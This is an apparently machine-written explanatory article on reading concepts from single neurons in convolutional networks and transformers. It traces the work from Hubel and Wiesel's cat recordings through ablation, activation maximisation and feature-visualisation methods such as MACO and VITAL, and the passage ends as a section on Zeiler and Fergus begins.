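# Reading Concepts from Neurons: Stimulation and Visualisation in Convolutional Networks and Transformers

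## What does it mean to read a concept from a neuron?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing a very large number of intermediate numbers. Researchers call each of these numbers a neuron, or unit, and its value for a given input its activation. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the outputs are right often enough, but nobody specifies what each neuron should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They can search for or synthesise inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, or force the neuron on or off and observe the output. In networks that classify images, this work suggested that early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects. The pattern has been less orderly in transformers, the networks behind current language models,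 for several possible reasons.

### Recordings from the cat's visual cortex

The method is older than convolutional networks and transformers. In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots of light onto the retina. For about a month the cells hardly responded. *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (Hubel, 1981) describes how this changed during one unusually stable recording. After three or four hours without a result, they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their apparatus when the cell began to fire rapidly. The edge of the glass had cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, and the cell was responding to that line rather than to the dot, but only when the line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

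Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded several hundred cells in 24 cats and studied 45 of the cells for two to nine hours each. For each cell they mapped the receptive field, the part of the retina from which light could influence its firing. Most fields contained areas where light raised the firing rate next to areas where light lowered it. One cell fired strongly when a slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, was vertical over its excitatory area. The same slit had no effect when horizontal, and neither did a spot covering the whole field, because excitation and inhibition cancelled out.

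Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. Both kinds respond to a line at a particular angle, but for a simple cell the line must also be in the right place, while for a complex cell it can fall almost anywhere in the receptive field. They tentatively suggested that a complex cell receives its input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly shifted positions, so that a line which excites any one of them also excites the complex cell. They also recognised that when small spots of light failed to map a cell, they had to try one shape after another, and that this method may make the best stimulus seem simpler or more complicated than it really is.

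### One photograph through a convolutional network

In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built the alternation of simple and complex cells into an artificial network, the neocognitron, which inspired the convolutional networks that came to dominate image recognition. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described one of these, GoogLeNet, which is a convenient example because much of the later work on single neurons used it.

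The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here seven pixels wide and seven high. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

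Here $x$ is the patch, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $a$ the activation. If the weights are positive on the left, negative on the right and balanced overall, the activation is high where a bright area meets a dark one along a vertical line and close to zero on an even grey, much as with a simple cell. The network repeats the calculation at every second pixel across and down, which gives each filter a 112 by 112 grid of activations, called a channel. The layer has 802,816 neurons but only 64 different detectors, so the "neuron" researchers study in a convolutional layer is usually a whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesised images, uses separate notation for the two. A neuron has a layer, a position and a channel number, while a channel covers all positions.

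The next layer pools the activations. It keeps only the highest value from each three-by-three neighbourhood in a channel, again moving two steps at a time, so the grid shrinks to 56 by 56. The pooled value often stays the same when an edge shifts by a pixel or two, which makes pooling the network's counterpart to the complex cell. Each pooled value depends on a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, its receptive field, and receptive fields keep growing in later layers.

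Later filters work on the channels of the layer below instead of on colours, so one filter can combine a vertical edge with a horizontal edge just above it. The layers gradually turn the photograph into a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 256 channels, then 14 by 14 with 512, then 7 by 7 with 1,024. The network then averages each of the 1,024 channels over all positions and uses the averages to compute scores for 1,000 classes, including Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Late channels draw on large parts of the image and feed almost directly into the class scores, so they could plausibly respond to dogs or dog heads, but this is not guaranteed, and a late channel could just as well respond to fur.

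### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. Many later language models keep only the part that produces text one piece at a time. Given the words "The dog chased the", such a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and adds a code for the token's position to that vector. Every layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

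A transformer block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token it computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, and combines them as follows:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The better one token's query matches another token's key, the larger the weight on that other token's value. Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. At the final "the" in the example, a large weight on "chased" would bring in information about the verb. A language model masks out all later tokens so it cannot copy the word it has to predict.

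The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum sets negative values to zero, and the second matrix reduces the result to 512 numbers. Researchers usually call those 2,048 inner values the neurons of a transformer. An inner layer four times as wide as the residual stream is still typical, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

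A transformer's feed-forward neuron resembles a convolutional channel. It has the same formula as a convolutional filter and applies the same weights at every position, and Vaswani and colleagues describe the feed-forward layer as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". The two differ in how information from other positions reaches them. *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, notes that a convolutional layer gathers information from neighbouring positions and transforms it in one step, whereas a transformer uses a separate attention layer to gather it. Since attention can connect distant positions in a single layer, a neuron in the first block may already depend on a word a hundred tokens back. Transformers therefore lack the gradual widening of the receptive field that gives a convolutional network part of its hierarchy.

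These neurons are also a more reasonable place to look for concepts than the individual numbers in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Inside the feed-forward layer, the maximum acts on each number separately, so a rotation there would change the result. It is therefore reasonable to hope that single neurons carry meaning, though a network may also spread its concepts over overlapping combinations of neurons (superposition), which researchers try to separate with sparse autoencoders.

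### Exciting a neuron and setting its value

"Stimulating" a neuron can mean two different things. The first is to stimulate it through its input, as Hubel and Wiesel did when they stimulated cells through the eye. In an artificial network, the experimenter can choose images or texts that produce a high activation, or construct them step by step, which is called activation maximisation. Both methods show what excites the neuron, but not how its activation affects later parts of the network.

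The experimenter can instead leave the input alone and overwrite the neuron's value. Ablation sets the value to zero or to its average, while clamping holds it at a chosen value. The rest of the network then runs as usual, so any difference in the output comes from that one change. Physiologists had only coarse versions of this method. Hubel and Wiesel cite a 1937 experiment in which cats kept some ability to distinguish brightness after surgeons removed the striate cortex on both sides. Hubel and Wiesel had recorded from cells in this area and found that they respond weakly to diffuse light, which suggested that the cells have little to do with overall brightness. The surgical result was consistent with this.

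The concept that activates a neuron does not always match the neuron's effect on the network's output. A neuron may fire for every dog yet barely affect the output because its outgoing weights are tiny or other neurons carry the same information. Conversely, clamping a neuron at ten times its usual maximum may make the network more likely to output "dog", even though no real photograph activates the neuron that strongly.

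### What "this neuron detects dogs" could claim

Someone who calls a unit a dog detector may be claiming that it fires for dogs, that it fires only for dogs, or that the network uses it to recognise dogs. These claims are logically independent, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that the unit fires for dogs, an experimenter needs to take a varied set of dog pictures, chosen without regard to the unit, and measure the share that drives its activation above some threshold. The images that excite the unit most don't provide this figure, because the top nine may all show dogs even if the unit does not fire for most other dogs. Real photographs also make it hard to tell which object the unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a picture of a bird on a branch, where a unit that fires may be responding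 to the bird or to the branch. Dog photographs often include grass, leads and collars, so to attribute the response to the dog, the experimenter has to change either the dog or its surroundings while keeping the other the same.

Whether the unit fires *only* for dogs depends on how it responds to pictures without dogs. Imagine 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them with dogs, and a unit that fires for 900 of the dogs and 900 of the other pictures. It catches 90% of the dogs, but half the pictures it fires for have no dog in them. In a collection of the same size with only 100 dogs, the same rates would give 90 dogs and 990 other pictures. A claim about selectivity therefore means little unless we know which pictures the unit was tested on, and those should include near misses. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet. The synthesised image for one channel looked like the top of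 a dog's head, with eyes. When the procedure was set to produce several differing images, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. The channel also responded to a real photograph of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars, and no single description seems to cover all three.

Showing that the network *uses* the unit to recognise dogs requires evidence from intervention. Ablating the unit should lower the scores for dog classes on dog pictures, and by more than it lowers the scores for other classes or than ablating randomly chosen units does. Clamping the unit at a value that real dogs produce should raise the dog scores on pictures without dogs. A null result after ablation is hard to interpret because other units may compensate for the loss. It is evidence against the claim that the network depends on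 this unit alone, but the unit may still contribute.

### Abstraction as something one can test

Later layers are often described as "more abstract", so the word needs a testable definition. Here, a neuron is more abstract the more its response depends on what an input depicts or means rather than on its pixels, position or exact wording. Hubel and Wiesel already used the word in nearly this sense when they wrote that complex cells respond to "the abstraction which we call orientation" over a considerable area of the retina. They could test this by moving a line, which should barely change the response, and by rotating it, which should change the response a lot.

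The test needs both changes that preserve the content and changes that alter it. For a dog unit, the changes that preserve the content might be a different breed, another pose, or a pencil drawing in place of a photograph. For a neuron in a language model, they might be a paraphrase or a translation. The changes that alter the content should keep the surface as similar as possible, for example a cat with the same fur in the same pose, or a sentence with one decisive word replaced. If $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average change in activation over pairs with the same content and $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the average over pairs with different content, an abstract neuron has a small $D_{\text{same}}$ and a large $D_{\text{diff}}$. A small $D_{\text{same}}$ is not enough by itself, because a dead neuron, which never responds to anything, has a $D_{\text{same}}$ of zero.

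Whether a neuron's response is abstract depends on which changes to the input are tried. A complex cell, for example, responds similarly when an edge shifts position but is sensitive to the edge's angle. In a convolutional network, some tolerance to position comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned about an object such as a dog, because a channel applies the same filter everywhere and pooling reduces the effect of small shifts.

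### Changing the architecture, the input, or both

A language model differs from GoogLeNet in at least three ways. It uses attention and feed-forward layers instead of convolutions, takes text instead of images, and predicts the next token instead of naming a class. The change from images to text also affects the methods, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. If neurons are harder to read in the language model, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible.

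Vision transformers help to separate them. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches, treated each patch as a token and otherwise followed the original transformer as closely as they could. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of GoogLeNet's input size becomes 196 tokens. Their smallest model has 12 blocks, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. A vision transformer classifies images, as GoogLeNet does, so differences between its neurons and those of a convolutional network point to the architecture. Where its neurons differ from a language model's, the likely source is text or the task.

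Comparing convolutional networks with transformers is complicated in practice because published models may also differ in their training data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, the vision transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. They matched or exceeded the convolutional networks' accuracy only when trained on collections of 14 to 300 million images. Transformers also vary in design. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examines language models whose feed-forward layers consist of many "experts", with a router that sends each token to only a few of them. It finds that neurons in these experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers.

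Another possibility is that the methods are at fault, rather than the architecture or the text. The channel that looked like a dog detector but fired for a spoon belonged to a convolutional network. If synthesised images could already mislead there, the same fault may explain part of the trouble with transformers.

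## How is an image made that excites a chosen neuron?

How much a synthesised image can mislead depends on how researchers made it. The basic method can be written in two formulas, but on its own it produces images that look like static. Most later work has tried to make the images recognisable, and each technique for doing so can add something that does not come from the neuron.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

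Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation. Before that, the obvious way to characterise a unit was to collect the existing images that excite it most, but then someone has to decide how many to keep and what they have in common. Erhan and colleagues dropped the restriction to existing images and treated the input itself as the thing to optimise. They kept the trained network's weights $\theta$ fixed and looked for

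$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(\theta, x)$$

where $a$ is the activation of the chosen unit, $\|x\|$ is the length of the image when one treats its pixel values as a single long vector, and $\rho$ is a constant.

The search starts from an image of random pixel values. The network processes it, and backpropagation, the calculation normally used in training, then gives the gradient: for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Training uses such gradients to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay as they are and the pixels change:

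$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is the step size. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average length of the images in their dataset, and stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

They tried this on small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For units in the third layer, they repeated the search from nine random starting images, and most of the searches ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because such a unit's activation is a complicated function of the input and could have many separate peaks. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the searches no longer ended at similar patterns, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were simple. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013)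 still applied the idea to convolutional networks that classify photographs.

### Two neurons small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a neuron only computes a weighted sum, $a = w \cdot x$, and inputs must have length 1. The sum equals $|w|$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so it is largest when the two point the same way, at $x = w/|w|$. For $w = (3, 4)$ this best input is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with an activation of 5. Gradient ascent approaches this input quickly. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so from $(1, 0)$, where the activation is 3, a step of size 1 leads to $(4, 4)$. Rescaling to length 1 gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and an activation of 4.95, and one more step with rescaling brings it to 4.999. Without the fixed length there would be no best input, since doubling $x$ doubles the activation.

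Erhan and colleagues point out that the best input for a first-layer filter is a picture of the filter's own weights, so no search is needed. They maximised the sum before the unit's nonlinearity. This matters for units that replace negative sums with zero. If the starting image gave a negative sum, the gradient after the nonlinearity would be zero and the search could not start.

The other neuron computes $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, as a pooling unit does. Among inputs of length 1, it has two best ones, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both with an activation of 1. Where $x_1$ is larger, the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so a search that starts at $(0.8, 0.6)$ ends at $(1, 0)$. A search that starts at $(0.6, 0.8)$ ends at $(0, 1)$. If $x_1$ stands for a red pepper and $x_2$ for a green one, a single synthesised image shows only one pepper and gives no sign that the neuron also detects the other. Erhan and colleagues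 considered averaging the results as one option, but here the average, rescaled to length 1, is $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has an activation of only 0.71.

Repeating the search helps only if the starting points are varied enough. If 90% of random starts lead to one peak, nine starts will all miss the other peak about 39% of the time.

### Choosing the target

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximise the activation of a whole channel. If the target is one neuron at one position, only the pixels in its receptive field change. Maximising the sum of squared activations over an entire layer gives DeepDream, which strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activations of several neurons that contribute to a prediction, and *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to the latents of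 a sparse autoencoder.

For an output class, the image can be optimised to raise either the class's raw score (the logit) or the probability that the softmax computes from all the scores. Suppose three classes each have a score of 2, and so a probability of one third. Raising the first score to 4 lifts its probability to 79%, but so does lowering the other two scores to 0. An image can therefore reach a high probability for "dog" by containing little evidence for anything else. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising raw scores gives better-looking images, and mentions this effect as the standard explanation. It also suggests that the softmax may be harder to optimise through, but does not settle which explanation is correct.

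An image optimised for a unit's raw score may excite other units too. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image synthesised for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, sometimes more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image shows what excites the "hartebeest" unit but not what distinguishes it from other units. To test selectivity, they recommend maximising the unit's softmax output, computed over all units in the layer.

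### Why the pixels turn to noise

Following the gradient without any restriction produces high-frequency noise, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply and no object is visible. The survey shows one such image that a classifier labels "bell pepper". *Feature Visualization* reports that some of what the neuron genuinely detects also appears if the optimisation runs long enough, but the noise dominates.

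Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and tiny changes to each of them, in the direction that raises the activation, can add up to a large effect. Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity. For example, a network can label a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after changes too small to notice.

The network's layout also contributes to the noise. GoogLeNet's pooling neighbourhoods overlap, so positions along each row alternate between belonging to one neighbourhood and two. The gradient reaches the shared positions by more routes on its way back to the pixels. *Feature Visualization* traces checkerboard patterns in the gradient to pooling and to filters that skip positions, though it does not present this as a full explanation of the noise.

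Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, attribute more of the problem to the gradient. A unit with a slightly negative sum passes no gradient back, and max pooling passes it only to the winning position, so a small change in the image can switch whole components of the gradient on or off. They replaced these hard switches with gradual ones in the backward pass only, and used no smoothness penalty. When they started from real photographs without ostriches, ten steps in the new direction produced recognisable ostrich necks and eyes, while ten ordinary gradient steps produced mostly noise. Since both searches began from the same photographs, the difference must come from the direction of the steps. However, for networks with hard switches, the exact local slope of the activation is the ordinary gradient, not the softened direction that produced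 the clearer pictures.

### Penalties, shifts and a change of coordinates

Most remedies keep the gradient and restrict the image. The simplest subtracts a penalty $R$ with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty may be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the squared length of the image, which discourages extreme pixel values. Blurring the image slightly at every step works similarly to penalising variation. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures because earlier images were hard to recognise, and *SALVE* still used total variation and squared length ten years later.

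These penalties suppress real detail as well as noise. Black and white stripes one pixel wide have a high total variation because each black pixel sits between white ones, and each white pixel between black ones. The penalty therefore discourages the correct image for a neuron that detects fine stripes. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in terms of probability. Maximising $a - \lambda R$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. The second factor is a prior, an assumption about which images are likely before the neuron's response is considered. If the penalty is total variation, soft shapes in the result may come from this prior and reveal little about the neuron.

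Random transformations are another way to suppress noise. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel positions cannot build up and only those that still excite the neuron afterwards can. *Feature Visualization* pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the same recipe to directions, after finding that plain optimisation often gives high-frequency artefacts. However, the resulting image always shows something that tolerates small shifts and turns, so a viewer may credit the neuron with a tolerance, and therefore some abstraction, that the procedure imposed.

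The same recipe also changes the coordinates used in the search. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves making up broad shapes and fast ones making up fine detail. The Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each wave. In photographs the slow waves are much stronger. *Feature Visualization* optimises the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy, which makes steps towards fine detail comparatively small. The red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, so the method also measures this correlation in the training images and removes it from the coordinates.

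A change of coordinates leaves the set of possible images and their activations unchanged, but it alters the direction of the steepest step. If the activation has several peaks, the search may therefore climb a different one. *Feature Visualization* could not determine whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also favour smoother images. The images kept improving with more steps, which suggests that the search had not finished, but the new coordinates reduced the noise even with every other remedy switched off.

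### Realism from an image generator

Penalties and shifts mainly fix local texture, so an image for "bell pepper" may still contain several scattered pieces of pepper and no whole one. Adding another piece of skin is an easy way to raise the activation, so it is unclear from such an image whether the network learned the shape of a pepper or only its shiny green skin.

To get coherent objects, Nguyen and other colleagues trained a second network, a generator, that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The 2019 survey describes the method. The search now moves through codes $h$ instead of pixels:

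$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; a(G(h)) - R(h)$$

Here $G(h)$ is the generated image, and the gradient passes back through both networks to the code. A small change in the code alters many pixels together, which makes high-frequency noise hard to produce. The results have natural colours and plausible overall shapes, and they resemble the real photographs that excite the unit most. However, they differ little from one another. A later version added a learned model of which codes are realistic, and a little random noise at each step for variety.

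This realism makes the images harder to use as evidence. A generator trained on photographs of animals has learned that fur usually comes with a head and legs. When used to excite the GoogLeNet channel that responds to fur texture, it could well produce a complete dog, and a viewer could not tell from the picture which parts raised the activation and which the generator added. The earlier methods' failures are easier to notice, because their images look artificial even to someone who doesn't know how they were made.

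*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes another way to correct scattered fragments. The method first produces a blurred shape in the middle of the image, then refines the central pixels for more steps than those at the edge. This usually gives one central object, as in most training photographs, but the image then no longer shows whether the neuron distinguishes one object from five.

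### Showing more than one preferred input

Different random starts often lead to similar images, even when a neuron has several preferred inputs. This is probably because images of random static, though different at every pixel, affect the later layers in nearly the same way, so the optimisation tends to move toward the same preferred input each time.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* starts its searches from averages of real photographs. For an output class, it takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and records the activations each one produces in a late layer. It compresses these records to two dimensions, sorts them into ten clusters, and averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. A separate search then starts from each of the ten blurred averages. For "bell pepper", this gave red, yellow and green peppers, single and in groups. For "grocery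 store", it gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. The method also works for neurons inside the network, using the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that most excite the neuron instead of the photographs of a class.

Some of the "grocery store" images excited another class more than the intended one, and the network labelled two of them "custard apple" and "fig". Nguyen and colleagues consider this result faithful because many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit. It also shows how much the starting image and the penalties can affect the final image. Researchers also choose the number of clusters, so the method produces ten images whether the neuron responds most to ten kinds of input or one.

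*Feature Visualization* does without photographs. It optimises several images at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image it computes a table $G$, the Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} c_i(p)\, c_j(p)$$

Here $c_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. An entry is large if the two channels are active at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which features occur together but not where in the image they are. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

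$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Here $g_a$ is the table of image $a$ written as one long list. The cosine between two such lists is 1 if the tables are proportional.

The neuron $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two channels at a single position, illustrates the effect when two inputs are optimised together. If both inputs end at $(1, 0)$, their tables are identical and the term is $-2$, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. If one ends at $(1, 0)$ and the other at $(0, 1)$, the cosine and the term are both 0. The activations are the same in both cases, so the joint objective is highest when each input shows a different half of what the neuron detects.

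The linear neuron has only one best input, but a heavily weighted diversity term still pushes the two inputs apart, which wrongly suggests that the neuron has two. *Feature Visualization* reports unrelated details, such as eyes, that appear only because the term makes the images differ. A sensible precaution is to compare how strongly each image excites the neuron. If one excites it much less than the others, the variation probably comes from the term.

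### MACO

These recipes worked on GoogLeNet and other networks of its time. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the Fourier recipe failed on newer, deeper networks, however many random transformations they added. They synthesised images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and compared the images' average frequency content with that of real photographs. The synthesised images had far more energy at high frequencies, while those made from older networks such as VGG did not.

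Their method, MACO, removes that possibility. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. Experiments on human vision indicate that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

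$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $r$ holds the average magnitudes and $\tau$ is a random transformation. High frequencies can never become stronger than in an average photograph, so no penalty weight is needed. Random crops and added noise are enough as transformations, and the search takes 256 steps.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 500 images, each made for one output class, for two vision transformers and a convolutional network. In the convolutional network, the distance between a synthesised image and real photographs of its class, measured on internal activations, was 1,248 for MACO and 1,837 for the Fourier recipe. They also gave the images to six other classifiers, one of which, VGG16, recognised the intended class in 90% of the MACO images made for the convolutional network and 20% of the Fourier images. MACO's advantage was small on the Fréchet inception distance (FID),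 a common measure of distance between two collections of images. For the convolutional network, MACO scored 313 and the Fourier recipe 318, where lower is better. People shown MACO images also predicted the networks' class scores better than people shown Fourier images.

For one vision transformer, removing parts of the method produced images that excited the unit more but were less similar to real photographs. The average class score was 5.1 with the complete method. It rose to 8.2 without the random crops and the step that makes unimportant areas transparent, and to 11.7 without the added noise as well.

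The fixed magnitudes also exclude some inputs. MACO cannot produce a regular grating of stripes, because a grating has nearly all its energy at one frequency and every image MACO makes must contain all frequencies in average proportions. For a neuron that responds to gratings, MACO can only return stripes mixed with other content. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs.

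### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for a new image that produces activations similar to those of real reference images in several layers, instead of maximising activation. For an output class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 patches that excite it most, each from a different photograph.

The comparison ignores position. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthesised image, and that sorting each reference image's values and averaging them rank by rank gives 0, 2 and 7. The largest value should move from 5 to 7, the smallest from 1 to 0 and the middle one from 3 to 2. The loss is the mean squared difference, here $(4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2$, and the search changes the pixels to lower it. Matching the values in this way discourages repeated fragments, because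 an image with ten dog heads would have too many high values in the channels that respond to dog heads. A penalty on variation and on extreme pixel values removes some of the remaining noise.

Matching all activations would also copy whatever often appears alongside the feature. If most photographs that excite a beak neuron show birds on grass, the channels that respond to grass are active too. For neurons inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the chosen neuron. Görgün and colleagues also tried this weighting on output classes, where they normally leave it out. For "agaric", a mushroom, the weighted image showed only the cap and its colour. The stem in the unweighted image had apparently come from the reference photographs and contributed little to the class score.

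Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO, the Fourier recipe and DeepInversion. DeepInversion is an older method that, like VITAL, uses activation statistics, but it produces images only for output classes. The table gives their results for the output classes of ResNet50, a convolutional network. "Recognised by ResNet50" is the share of images that ResNet50 assigns to the intended class. "Recognised by CLIP" is the share that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, assigns to the intended class.

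| Method | Recognised by ResNet50 | FID (lower is closer to photographs) | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not given | not given | 69.1% |

VITAL's FID is low partly because VITAL matches activations, and FID measures how well activations match. CLIP provides a fairer test because it was not used to make the images. For one of the vision transformers, CLIP recognised 68.2% of the VITAL images but only 64.8% of real photographs. Images that are easier to recognise than photographs are closer to textbook illustrations of the class than to the network's usual inputs.

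Görgün and colleagues ran a harder comparison on 90 neurons inside ResNet50, setting the synthesised images against the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. The AUC, the share of pairs in which the synthesised image gives the higher activation, was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier recipe and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier recipe and MACO are designed to maximise activation, yet their images usually excited the neuron less than these photographs did. This fits the trade-off Fel and colleagues had measured, so "activation maximisation" can be a misleading name once the restrictions are in place.

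VITAL instead depends on its reference images. When Görgün and colleagues contaminated the reference set with 20 images from outside the class, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class. Since the images looked quite different but the network's decision did not change, much of what a viewer sees in them must come from the choice of references. For inner neurons, VITAL uses the top dataset examples as references, so it inherits their main weakness, which is that they may show only one of several things the neuron responds to.

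VITAL can also use the references to separate unrelated things that excite the same channel. One ResNet50 channel responds both to burritos and to the bodies of dogs. MACO produced a single mixed image for it, whereas VITAL sorted 1,000 patches into clusters and produced one image for each. VITAL has trouble with complicated scenes such as an ambulance, and in one vision transformer its images for "scorpion" and "water snake" were not recognisable.

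### Sampling instead of searching for the best image

Zhou and colleagues object to the single best image itself, even where it looks natural. They would rather draw many images from a distribution that starts with natural images and gives more weight to those with a high activation:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the weighting. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 for foxes, which appear in 0.1% of images, 4 for cars, which appear in 1%, and 0 for everything else. Maximisation gives a fox. With $\beta = 2$, about 56% of the samples would show cars, 42% foxes and 2% something else. As $\beta$ grows, the share of cars falls towards zero and the method approaches maximisation.

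Zhou and colleagues draw such samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, they push the picture towards higher activation. They tested this on 100 features that a method related to the sparse autoencoder had found in the image model DINOv3, comparing all methods at roughly equal activations. Four human raters scored how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO. The diffusion model is a learned prior with the same drawback as the earlier generators, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it may miss patterns that matter to the network but do not occur in natural images.

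## What do the neurons in successive layers of a convolutional network respond to?

A synthesised image reflects both what excites the neuron and what the synthesis method favours, so on its own it is weak evidence of what a layer responds to. The claim that convolutional networks progress from responding to edges in early layers to objects in later ones is also based on evidence from real photographs, labelled image regions and, for a few channels, the network's weights.

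### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took photographs that strongly excited a channel and identified the pixels that caused the response. Their network had five convolutional layers followed by three other layers, the last of which produced scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

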